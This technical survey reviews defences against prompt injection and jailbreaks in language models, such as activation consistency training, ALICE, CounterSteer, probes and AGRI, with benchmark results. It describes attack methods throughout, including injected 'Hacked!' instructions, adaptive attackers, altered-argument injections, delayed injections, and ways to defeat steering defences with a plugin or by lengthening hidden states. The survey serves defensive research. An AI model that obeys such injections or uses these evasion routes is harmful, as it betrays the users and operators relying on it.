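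Training on injections written as text works to some extent. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it protected Google's Gemini models even with some tools absent from the training data, and that it need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The same paper found that large gains in general ability had not brought similar gains in resistance to injection, and warns that nobody can quantify the protection against unknown attacks.

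Transfer is imperfect even between types of injection. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved content. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on injections in varied wrappers, such as retrieved documents and tool output. On mathematics problems, this cut the success of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. Since moving an identical attack to another channel can nearly triple its success, robust refusal of harmful requests is weak evidence that an assistant will ignore a harmless one in an invoice.

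## Training a model to ignore injected text by matching activations

Activation consistency training adds an injection to a prompt, then adjusts the model's weights until the injected prompt produces nearly the same hidden states as the clean one. It trains against whatever change the injected text causes in the hidden states, whereas latent adversarial training searches for the change that does the most damage. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for jailbreaks and for sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapted it to prompt injection.

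Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching hidden states would help. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question containing a user's wrong guess, they overwrote its hidden states with those from the same question without the guess. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the edit and 65% when they edited only one layer. In a real attack the clean prompt isn't available, so training has to teach the model to produce the clean states itself.

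### One clean and one injected prompt

Shah and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to summarise an email. The injected version adds an instruction to print exactly "Hacked!". The chat template ends both prompts with the same tokens, usually about six. In gpt-oss-20b, these tokens close the user's message and open the assistant's turn and its reasoning. Because they come after the injection, attention can carry the injection's effects into their hidden states, and the model begins its reply from the last of these tokens.

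A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt, and the software stores its hidden states at the shared tokens in every layer. The copy in training reads the injected prompt. For each pair, the loss is the squared distance between the two sets of states:

match(injected, clean) = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(injected)_(ℓ,t) − h_0(clean)_(ℓ,t)‖²

Here ℓ runs over the layers and t over the shared tokens, h_θ is a state in the copy being trained and h_0 one in the frozen copy. Freezing the target stops the model from lowering the loss by making both prompts produce the same meaningless state. A second term compares the two copies on harmless prompts, to preserve ordinary behaviour:

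loss = match(injected, clean) + λ · match(harmless, harmless)

Suppose the last token's hidden state has two entries, the first for the summary task and the second for the order to print "Hacked!". The original model's state is (3, 0) for the clean prompt and (1, 2) for the injected one, so the squared distance is (1 − 3)² + (2 − 0)² = 8. Adding (2, −2) to every state would reduce the distance to 0, but it would move a harmless prompt's state from (3, 0) to (5, −2), which adds 8 to the second term of the loss. With λ = 1, the best fixed vector is (1, −1), which leaves a total loss of 4. The loss can approach 0 only if the model corrects the state when an injection is present and leaves it alone otherwise.

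Even a perfect match gives the first token of the reply the same probabilities as the clean prompt would, but later tokens can still attend to the injected words, whose hidden states the loss does not include. Irpan and colleagues suggest this as one reason their edit failed 14% of the time.

### Matching activations against matching outputs

The main alternative is to train the model to answer the injected prompt with the text the original model wrote for the clean one. This output training is also a form of consistency training and uses the same pairs of prompts. For a reasoning model, the target includes the chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. Activation training covers the same six or so positions however long the model reasons.

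Output training was at first better at preventing jailbreaks. When Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. But the output-trained model also answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, while the activation-trained model answered 88.3%. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 4B, output training pushed the hidden states of the paired prompts further apart, so the two methods evidently change a model in different ways.

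Shah and colleagues compared them on five reasoning models, using 500 injected pairs and 500 harmless prompts. In 90% of the injections, a plain instruction was inserted at a random place in the data. The rest put a fake finished answer before the instruction. The static tests used three sets of fixed attacks. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate 1.5-billion-parameter attacker model against each defended model. The attacker wrote eight suffixes for each example, and they counted the attack as successful on that example if any suffix made the reply start with "Hacked!".

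The table gives attack success rates on AlpacaFarm, the benchmark for both tests. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 91% to 100% of examples when there was no defence.

| Model | Static, no defence | Static, activation training | Static, output training | Adaptive, activation training | Adaptive, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
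| gpt-oss-20b | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

On gpt-oss-20b, output training beat activation training on all three static tests. The gap was clearest on Open-Prompt-Injection, a set of classification tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. The adaptive attacker reversed the order, so an operator who relied on the static tests would have chosen the method that was weaker against it. On Gemma, both methods were almost perfect against fixed attacks but almost useless against the adaptive attacker.

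The static columns are averages over single attempts, while the attacker gets eight tries in the adaptive columns, which exaggerates the gap between static and adaptive results. If each try had the same independent chance of success, the Qwen3-8B results would imply a success rate per try of about 11% after activation training and 30% after output training. Even 11% is far above the static rate of 0.7%.

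On Phi-4-reasoning, an apparent exception, output training had a lower adaptive rate than activation training, but the difference is within the margin of error. Output training also reduced the model's accuracy on Open-Prompt-Injection's tasks without any attack from 69.6% to 6.7%, while activation training reduced it to 66.8%.

Activation training defended gpt-oss-20b better than output training did, but it again reduced accuracy on the same clean tasks, from 88.8% to 72.1%, while output training kept it at 86.0%. Under adaptive attack, the activation-trained model completed the user's task without being hijacked in at least one of eight attempts on 39.8% of examples, compared with 68.5% for the output-trained model. The attacker never succeeded against the activation-trained model on 63% of examples, so on at least 23% of examples the model neither obeyed the attacker nor completed the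 user's task in any of the eight attempts.

The comparison also somewhat favours activation training, because Shah and colleagues tuned its settings for each model but used nearly the same output training recipe for all of them. And each defended model faced its own attacker, so some of the differences may come from how well each attacker happened to learn. Activation training's advantage on both Qwen models and gpt-oss-20b is still large enough to take seriously, though a small attacker model could often beat both defences.

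Jailbreaks were much easier to stop. Shah and colleagues trained separate models for this on about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version. An adaptive attacker with up to 40 attempts per request then succeeded on 0% of requests to Qwen3-8B, 1% to gpt-oss-20b and 33% to Gemma, compared with 30%, 1% and 57% after output training. One likely reason is that the original models already refuse most of the undisguised requests, so the training only has to trigger the same response to disguised ones. An assistant that ignores an injection has to carry on with a different task each time.

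### The direction that controls refusal

Shah and colleagues examined what the jailbreak training had changed. They ran the original and trained models on the same jailbreaks and averaged the difference between their hidden states at the shared tokens:

d = mean(h_trained − h_original), scaled to length 1

This is a difference in means between two models instead of two sets of prompts. They then added d to the original model's states at later layers, or subtracted it from the trained model's. On Qwen3-8B, the refusal rates were:

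| Dose | Original model plus d, jailbreaks | Trained model minus d, jailbreaks | Original model plus d, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

Subtraction restores compliance because it removes the shift that training added. If a jailbreak produces the state h in the original model and h + 8d in the trained one, subtracting 8d gives back h, the state from which the original model complied. This would not work if training had shifted different jailbreaks in unrelated directions, or had thoroughly changed how later layers respond to h. Most of the defence on Qwen3-8B therefore seems to be a single shift that the model learned to apply only to harmful requests.

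The result was less clean on other models. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, but adding d also made it refuse 56% of harmless requests. On Phi-4-reasoning the reversal was partial, and many replies were empty. On Gemma, subtracting d left refusals at 98%, and on gpt-oss-20b only adding d gave usable results. A comparison with random vectors of equal length would help, since *The Rogue Scalpel* showed that random vectors can break refusal too.

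*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration in Gemma-3-4B after training against sycophancy. Three methods that match internal states moved the model in closely related directions, while training on outputs moved it in a different direction. On prompts where training to match internal states had corrected a sycophantic answer, copying a single middle-layer state from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain.

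The refusal decision also seems to precede the reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' chain of thought with reasoning that had led the original model to comply. The activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most output-trained models followed the planted reasoning. However, activation matching needs suitable pairs. When Gautam and colleagues used it on pairs that differed only in the opening of the model's answer, the model learned almost nothing because the prompts in each pair were already the same. Output training on those pairs eliminated the attack.

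An attacker with white-box access can easily remove a defence concentrated in one activation direction. For example, a malicious steering plugin could add one fixed vector and switch off the refusals that an operator had trained into the model.

The sender of an email cannot subtract d, but if the weights are public, they could search for wording that pushes the hidden states the opposite way. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks. They recovered the direction only from models trained against jailbreaks, so nobody has shown that resistance to injections can be removed with a single vector.

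### ALICE and agents that call tools

Shah and colleagues tested single replies, not agents that call tools. *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness*, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, applies a related idea to agents. Its method, ALICE, trains a LoRA adapter on pairs of agent runs. According to *ALICE adapters*, memo-ozdincer's model card for the released weights, the two runs differ only in the injected instruction, and training pulls the hidden states of the harmful run towards those of the benign one. ALICE does this at the tokens the model writes, including its tool calls. Shah and colleagues match states just before the reply begins, so their loss does not directly constrain those later tokens.

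On AgentDojo with Llama-3.3-70B, ALICE cut average attack success from 14.04% to 0.31% over 13 attacks and four groups of tasks. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell only from 43.9% to 41.7%. The model card, but not the abstract, reports a larger drop in benign utility (the share of tasks completed when there is no attack), from 59.9% to 53.6%. ALICE needs no second model or extra pass at run time. A related method, ODILE, also made successful attacks very rare, but the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack, so how well the agent still works depends heavily on the choice of target state.

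The model card reports attack success of at most 0.6% in every test on five other Llama and Qwen models. These tests included "engineered" attacks and altered versions of the data, but neither the abstract nor the card mentions any attack optimised against ALICE. The 0.31% result therefore comes from a fixed list of attacks and is comparable to the results in the static columns for Shah and colleagues' models.

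Tests on fixed lists of attacks have given misleading results before. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, a filter called PIGuard stopped every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini shopping agent but let through 13.3% of the generated ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that static benchmarks overestimate four kinds of defence. The paper's own defence trains an agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task, and it kept attack success below 10% against six families of adaptive attack on AgentDojo. ALICE's reported attack success is lower, but this result is better evidence because the attacks were adaptive.

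### What real injections leave uncovered

Activation consistency training replaces the worst-case perturbation δ of latent adversarial training with one that text has produced:

δ_text = h(injected) − h(clean)

Injected prompts cause the changes in activations used in training, so every injected state is one that a prompt can produce. The trainer also does not have to choose a limit on the size of the changes. A perturbation found by search could erase all evidence of where a command came from, whereas an injected prompt still contains the markers that separate the task from the data, so the model has something to learn from. The drawback is that the training covers only the changes its own examples cause, plus whatever the model generalises from them.

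Activation training generalised well to other fixed attacks. Shah and colleagues kept the SEP benchmark out of training, and attack success on it still fell from 73.9% to 2.7% on Qwen3-8B and from 73.6% to 3.5% on Gemma. But good results on fixed attacks guarantee little against adaptive ones. The adaptive attacker found wording whose effects the training had not taught the models to cancel, and on Gemma it did so for nearly every example.

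The position of the text can matter as much as its wording. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, always placing the hint before the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, activation training removed 82% of the hints' influence when they came before the answer options but only 17% when they came after, even for hints that had been about equally persuasive. Shah and colleagues inserted most of their injections at random places, which may be why their models handled SEP's varied positions.

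Timing can defeat a defence in a similar way. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained on outputs to prefer answers that ignore injections. The success rate of immediate injections on AgentDojo fell from 18.7% to zero. But when the planted instruction told the model to wait for a later, innocent message from the user, 11.8% still succeeded, all of them at that later message, when the instruction was already part of the conversation's history. Activation training on single replies also has no delayed injections in its data, though nobody seems to have tested it on them.

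Shah and colleagues also put the task in the system prompt and the untrusted data in the user's message, whereas an email assistant has to distinguish the user's message from a tool result. In *TRACER*, Mishra and colleagues trained their small Qwen model on retrieved documents and tool output together, but attacks still succeeded 13.9% of the time on average across framings.

A model may also learn to ignore useful text. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, activation training and three other kinds of consistency training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The loss rewards a model for ignoring the added text whether or not that text is useful. If the right response in every training pair is to disregard the inserted instruction, the model sees no examples where it should follow one, such as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email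 from their manager.

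## Steering tool results at run time

Activation consistency training changes a model's weights so that the model corrects its own hidden states when it reads an injection. An operator can instead correct the hidden states of tool results while the model runs, without changing the weights.

CounterSteer, which Russinovich of Microsoft Azure published in September 2026, subtracts a fixed vector from every token of every tool result. It has no detector, so an attacker can't get past it by making an injection look harmless to a classifier. But the edit also changes how the model reads every ordinary email and web page.

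### Finding a direction that controls obedience

The hard part is choosing the vector. The recipe has five steps, and the operator repeats all of them for each model.

1. The model reads many versions of an injected instruction. They differ in how much authority the instruction claims, in its voice, in the action it requests, and in whether the legitimate context tells the model to follow instructions in the document. The software records whether the model obeys and averages the hidden states over the injected words. It then subtracts the average of each group of versions that share a source document and a delegation setting, so that the document's topic can't leak into the vector.
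2. At each layer, the software takes the difference in means between the injections the model followed and those it resisted.
3. The operator ranks the candidate directions. A good one comes out nearly the same from separate parts of the data, and it also separates followed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority that the fit left out.
4. The operator steers with the best candidates on new attacks. Subtracting the direction must make the model obey less often, and adding it must make the model obey more often.
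5. The operator refits the surviving direction on the full set of examples and searches for layers and a dose that block attacks while the model still acts on ordinary requests.

The fourth step, adding the direction, is the most important because subtraction alone would be weak evidence. Any vector that damages the model may also stop it from carrying out the attacker's task, but damage should not make it carry out that task more often. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 106 billion parameters. It also raised the rate by 11 to 22 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b and by 14 on Qwen3-30B, whereas random directions never raised it. On Gemma-4-31B, the attacks in this test already succeeded every time, so only subtraction could be tested.

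### The edit to each token

For each token of a tool result, the software replaces the hidden state h with

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the fitted direction, scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and σ is the standard deviation of the fitting examples' hidden states along d. The dose α is therefore measured in standard deviations. The division and multiplication restore the state's original length, so the edit changes only its direction.

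Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first for "this is an instruction to follow" and the second for everything else the text conveys. The direction d is (1, 0), σ is 0.5 and α is 8, so the edit subtracts 4 from the first entry. A token in an injected command has the state (4, 3), with length 5. Subtraction removes the instruction signal and gives (0, 3), with length 3. Rescaling to the original length then gives (0, 5).

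A token in a harmless sentence might have the state (0, 5), with no instruction signal to remove. Subtraction gives (−4, 5), and rescaling to length 5 gives about (−3.1, 3.9). The edit moves the token away from its original state and weakens its content from 5 to about 3.9. A defence that applies this edit without checking for an attack can therefore harm ordinary work.

The deployed versions edit three layers, such as 12, 16 and 20 in gpt-oss-20b, and only while the model reads the tool result. Attention then carries the effect of the edits forward to the words the model writes. Steering adds no measurable time, as gpt-oss-20b reads its input in 0.181 seconds with it and 0.182 without. A conversation with no tool results produces exactly the same output as it would without steering.

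### Five models

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo cases. In this table, benign utility is the number of ordinary tasks the model completed with the defence, as a percentage of the number it completed without it.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
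| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The 100% for Llama is weak evidence, because that model completes only about a quarter of the tasks with or without the defence. For gpt-oss-20b, the 94.4% was measured after Russinovich converted unusual spaces and dashes to ordinary ones in every condition. The model often writes these characters, and AgentDojo's checkers reject answers that contain them in place of ordinary ones. Without the conversion, the figure is 85.2%.

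On AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder, more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39.3% to 3.1% on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2% to 2.1% on Qwen3-30B. GLM-4.5-Air did worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, with attack success falling only from 15.6% to 6.7% and benign utility dropping to 78.8%.

Simpler tests, in which the model reads one web page and then acts, separate two kinds of attack. In a tool hijack, the injection gets the model to call a tool the attacker chose. In an altered-argument attack, the model makes the call the user wanted but with a value the attacker supplied, such as a different email address. On both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer cut tool hijacks from 98% of 52 cases to none. Altered arguments fell from 96% to 13.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 100% to 17.3% on Qwen3-30B.

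These figures come from examples that Russinovich kept out of tuning and ran once. A modified version of CounterSteer beat the deployed one in every comparison during development, but on the held-out altered-argument test it let through 16.7% of attacks, against 4.2% for the deployed version in the same run. Russinovich therefore rejected the modified version.

CounterSteer can also fail against tool hijacks. When GLM-4.5-Air worked through one of the test sets over several turns, attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time without the defence and 78.1% with it. The software was steering the injected text correctly, so the vector was too weak or pointed the wrong way for that setting, a problem Russinovich leaves open.

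### Reasoning over steered text

To measure how much the edit interferes with reading, Russinovich put standard test questions inside a tool result and had gpt-oss-20b answer them:

| Test | Undefended | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| IFEval (following formatting instructions) | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Part of the drop on IFEval is intended, because the instructions the model ignored were inside a tool result. The drop on MMLU is a real loss. Accuracy held up when the right answer was the first option and fell by 9 to 12 points when it came later. In about half of the failures, the model compared the later options poorly and tended to pick the first, and in the rest it kept quoting the question until it ran out of tokens.

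Steering harms summaries less than it first appears to. A judge model rated 38.5% of gpt-oss-20b's steered outputs on one set of web pages as equivalent to the undefended ones. But when the undefended model ran twice on the same pages, the judge rated only 46.2% of the pairs as equivalent. Averaged over four test sets, the equivalence rate was about 7 to 9 points lower with steering than between two undefended runs. This would hardly affect an assistant that only forwards or files emails, but one that has to choose between options listed in a document might choose worse.

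### Rival defences

Russinovich ran the main alternatives on the same 180 cases, writing his own versions where no code was available. Spotlighting puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to obey anything between them. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are classifiers that scan tool results and delete those that look like attacks. CachePrune deletes parts of what the model has stored about the tool result. SecAlign fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that ignore injections.

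Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another rival, AGRI, in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. AGRI uses a probe to detect an injection, then starts the model's reasoning with a short warning against following it.

The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b. The last column shows success rates for an attacker that rewrites its injections to get past each defence. CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

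| Defence | Fixed attacks | Benign utility | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 67.3% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 88.7% | 30.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| SecAlign | not comparable | 90.4% | 16.0% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% |

PIGuard stops nearly all the fixed attacks, but it also deletes 56% of harmless tool messages. PromptGuard-2 deletes no harmless messages, but when it catches an attack, it also deletes the legitimate data in the same message. Under attack, the assistant completed 71.6% of the users' tasks with CounterSteer, 55.1% with no defence, 31.1% with PromptGuard-2 and 10.6% with PIGuard.

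SecAlign is CounterSteer's closest competitor. The two had similar benign utility and results against the adaptive attacker. In an older AgentDojo run with a shorter output limit, SecAlign let through 9 of 180 attacks and CounterSteer 12, a difference well within chance. SecAlign was better on altered arguments, allowing none in 70 held-out cases, while CounterSteer allowed 3 in 66. An operator who can fine-tune a model therefore has good reason to consider SecAlign first. CounterSteer has the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, so the operator can change the dose or switch it off. Russinovich compared them on only one model and did not test them together.

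The ranking also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard cut attack success from 10.0% to 0.6%, compared with 5.0% for CounterSteer, and kept 92.3% of benign utility. A weak model completes so few tasks that PIGuard's mistakes do little further harm.

### Attackers who adapt

The adaptive column comes from AutoDojo, whose attacker sees how the defended assistant responds and rewrites each injection for up to six rounds. CounterSteer sharply reduced the attacker's success rate on two of the three models tested this way, from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. On Llama-3.1-8B the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%, and CachePrune did better, at 25.2%.

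On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's four starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 points, compared with about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defences. Many of the remaining successes came from banking tasks, where the successful text was an invented item on a bill. That text contains no instruction, so stopping the model from treating it as one does not help.

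Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and dose. The attacker used GCG, the gradient search for token strings, to optimise a suffix against the defended model, and compromised 2 of 52 episodes. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The optimised suffixes were also weak attacks. Without any defence, they worked in 22 of 52 episodes, while the plain injections worked in 26. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the defence resists good optimisation.

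A different attack exploits the fixed size of the edit, which turns a long hidden state less than a short one. In the two-entry example, if an attacker doubles the injected token's state to (8, 6), subtracting 4 leaves (4, 6), which still has a strong instruction signal. The edit turns this state by 19 degrees, compared with 53 degrees for the original. On gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the states by a quarter would make many altered-argument attacks work again. However, none of 14 ways of rewriting the text lengthened the instruction tokens' states by even 1%.

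Someone who could write to the hidden states directly would defeat CounterSteer immediately, by lengthening them or adding the vector back.

Russinovich's replay of the winning LLMail-Inject emails gave a clearer result but was a less demanding test, because nobody had adapted the emails to CounterSteer. On gpt-oss-20b, 128 of 2,052 attempts succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 succeeded without a defence and none with CounterSteer.

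Several attacks remain untested or unresolved:

- More than six rounds of rewriting, or a live competition against CounterSteer.
- Text optimised to have little of the fitted direction in its hidden states. Earlier work showed that an attacker with a copy of the model can search for text that reproduces a steering vector's effect, so a search for text that offsets the defender's vector seems feasible.
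- Any adaptive attack on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air.
- Gradient attacks suited to Qwen3-30B, where the tests were inconclusive because their target skipped the reasoning that the model does before it acts.
- Injections that the model copies into its own reasoning and then obeys. Russinovich tried this, but the attack rarely worked even without a defence, so the test could not show much.

Text that a user pastes into their own message also goes unprotected, because the software steers only tool results.

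### When the attacker changes one argument

Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a summary to a colleague, and the retrieved page says that the colleague's address has changed. The user did want an email sent, so the attack changes only the address. To test such attacks, Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 samples and counted a sample as broken if any wording worked. All 18 samples broke without a defence, 17 with CachePrune, 13 with CounterSteer and one with SecAlign. Against tool hijacks, CounterSteer failed on 3 of 18.

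CounterSteer still reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%. These counts include any case where the injection altered the targeted argument, but the attacker's exact text got through in only one sample. This difference matters more if the attacker needs a particular bank account number than if any wrong value does harm.

Russinovich used probes to look for the point at which the model decides whether to adopt the attacker's value. A probe on the injected words predicted the outcome barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 (chance is 0.5). Probes at the end of the prompt did no better. Probes applied while the model was writing the argument reached 0.82 to 0.90. In his account, the model first quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and adopts the value later. By then the instruction is in text the model has generated, which CounterSteer does not steer.

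That explanation seems incomplete, because attacks succeeded almost as often when he also steered those words. At the highest strength that left the model working normally, they succeeded in 4 of 65 cases, compared with 5 of 65 without the extra steering, and the search over wordings still found successful attacks on 11 of 18 samples. He infers that the probe's reading at that point reflects a decision the model has already made. The earlier decision may exist in a form that these linear probes can't read.

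The choice of fitting examples probably contributes to the failure. Most of them varied how much authority the injection claimed, and the resulting vector cut the success of attacks that claim authority by 65% to 79%, but that of bare instructions by only 34%. A polite correction to an email address claims no authority, so the vector has less to remove. SecAlign's success shows that a model can learn to resist these attacks, although its training included the same kinds of wording as the test.

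### When the user hands over authority

Some requests tell the assistant to obey a document, for example "read this file and follow its instructions precisely". If an attacker has added a line to the file, obeying that line is arguably what the user asked for. Russinovich treats such cases as out of scope, because the fault lies in how much authority the user gave the document.

In AgentDojo, 36 of the 180 cases are like this. They include all 14 attacks that got past CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b in the main run. None of the 141 other cases with a valid result was compromised, whereas 55 of them were without a defence. He drew this distinction after examining the failures, which could have biased the comparison in the defence's favour. But he classified the cases using only the user's request and applied the same classification to every condition, so the contrast is convincing.

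An operator still has to deal with both kinds of failure. Russinovich suggests adding a control such as ROPE, which accepts a value in a protected argument only if it came from the user or from a source the user named. He did not test the combination.

### Detecting an attack without controlling the response

Two of Russinovich's candidate directions, the role direction on Qwen3-30B and a "prohibition" direction, detected attacks but did not control the response. Steering with the prohibition direction left attack success at 29.9%, compared with 30.3% without steering. He concludes that this direction reflects the model's decision but does not cause it.

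Dong and colleagues found the same gap on a larger scale. They trained probes on eight models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. They also detected attacks that had been rewritten until they succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B. Yet in the hardest settings Qwen3-8B followed 47.2% of injections, even though its hidden states contained the information needed to detect them.

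AGRI uses the probe to decide when to insert a warning into the model's reasoning. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, from 34.6% to 0% on Qwen3.5-27B and from 44.0% to 7.0% on gpt-oss-20b. This selective use preserved more ordinary ability than inserting the warning every time. Undefended, gpt-oss-20b completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.8% when the probe controlled the warning and 56.0% when the warning was always inserted.

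But the model can ignore a warning. When Russinovich ran the adaptive attacker against his version of AGRI, the attacker succeeded 41.1% of the time on Qwen3-30B, more than twice its rate against CounterSteer. The probe often fired and the software inserted the warning, but the model carried out the attack anyway. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI held up slightly better than CounterSteer, so neither method is clearly better across models.

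A probe can also score highly by detecting something other than the attack. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe with an AUC of 0.998 on a model that reads web pages as images. The training labels recorded only whether a visible overlay was present, so the score isn't evidence that the model recognised a malicious instruction. Dong and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on unfamiliar attacks, and found that small training sets encourage such shortcuts. They also compared each probe's readings with 128 possible explanations, such as "a tool output contains a directive about how I should respond". The best match differed between models, and it was never the plain statement that there was a risk of prompt injection.

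### Steering for images and for tool descriptions

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, defended models against instructions hidden in images, video and audio. ARGUS first uses a probe to check for an injection. If it finds one, it steers the model away from the injected instruction, strongly on the first token and then only as much as each later token needs. If a final probe finds that the model still seems to be obeying the attacker, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

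The success rate of image attacks fell from 25.1% to 0.1%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 49.6%. Without the final filter, 4.3% of image attacks still succeeded. Lu and colleagues also found that several perpendicular directions separated the two behaviours, and that some harmed ordinary answers more than others. They therefore searched for a combination that blocked attacks with the least damage, which raised accuracy on images under attack from 44.5% to 46.3%.

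These results are less impressive than they look, because the test attacks all used the same kind of trigger phrase and told the model to print random strings, and the attacker could not adapt to the defence. Steering the words a model writes worked here but did not help CounterSteer with altered arguments. Printing a string instead of answering a question is an obvious change of task, which a probe can recognise at once.

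CounterSteer edits only what tools return, so it would miss an attack hidden in a tool's description. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, an early study listed for ICML 2026, tested steering against such attacks on Qwen3-8B. A difference-in-means vector often worked by making the attack less prominent to the model, while a vector built from sparse autoencoder features often broke loops in the model's reasoning. A third method, which computed a new vector for each input, could defend better but was easy to overdo. The study recommends checking how a defence works and how it affects ordinary tasks, as well as how many attacks it blocks.

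### Steering under reworded input

A defender fits a steering vector on one set of texts and then applies it to text that the attacker writes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested how well steering holds up when the wording changes. They steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters towards personas, such as religious or conscientious, and asked yes-or-no questions. Automatic searches then swapped words for synonyms or altered characters, keeping the meaning roughly the same, until the steered model stopped giving the intended answer.

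They measured how often the vector still pushed the answer in the intended direction, compared with the unsteered model's answer to the same reworded question. In the worst case, which used a vector from principal component analysis on Qwen3-14B, this share fell from 74% to 10%. For difference in means, the method CounterSteer uses, the main results ranged from almost no change to a fall of 49 percentage points. Rewording the examples used to fit the vector could also shift the apparent best layer by more than ten positions.

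The searches looked for the most harmful rewording, so ordinary typos should matter less. The study also did not involve prompt injection, and CounterSteer adds a much more careful test of whether a direction works. But an attacker would be likely to run such a search. The bland corrections that got past CounterSteer are a mild version of the same problem, since they were written to get the same wrong value but in words unlike those used to build the vector.

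Le and Le tried fitting vectors on reworded examples. This partly restored the effect for two of the four steering methods, mostly on the larger models, and usually did little harm on ordinary questions. An operator using CounterSteer could similarly add mild corrections to the fitting data, though this might still not affect the part of the decision that happens during the model's reasoning.

### Refitting for each model

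An operator who switches models has to repeat the whole procedure, collecting examples of obedience from the new model's own behaviour and choosing the direction, its scale, the layers and the dose again. Adding the optional role direction helped on gpt-oss-20b, while the configuration selected for Qwen3-30B used only the behavioural direction.

Models respond differently to the same injection. gpt-oss-20b obeyed more often as an instruction claimed more authority, while Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air obeyed firm instructions most often. When an injection explicitly claimed to override earlier instructions, Gemma never altered an argument in 72 attempts. Such injections alone would therefore have provided no examples of obedience for fitting Gemma's vector.

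The screening scores cannot replace the later tests. Directions fitted on separate parts of GLM-4.5-Air's data had a cosine similarity of about 0.32, below the guideline of 0.70, but the final direction still passed the steering test and blocked most attacks on AgentDojo.

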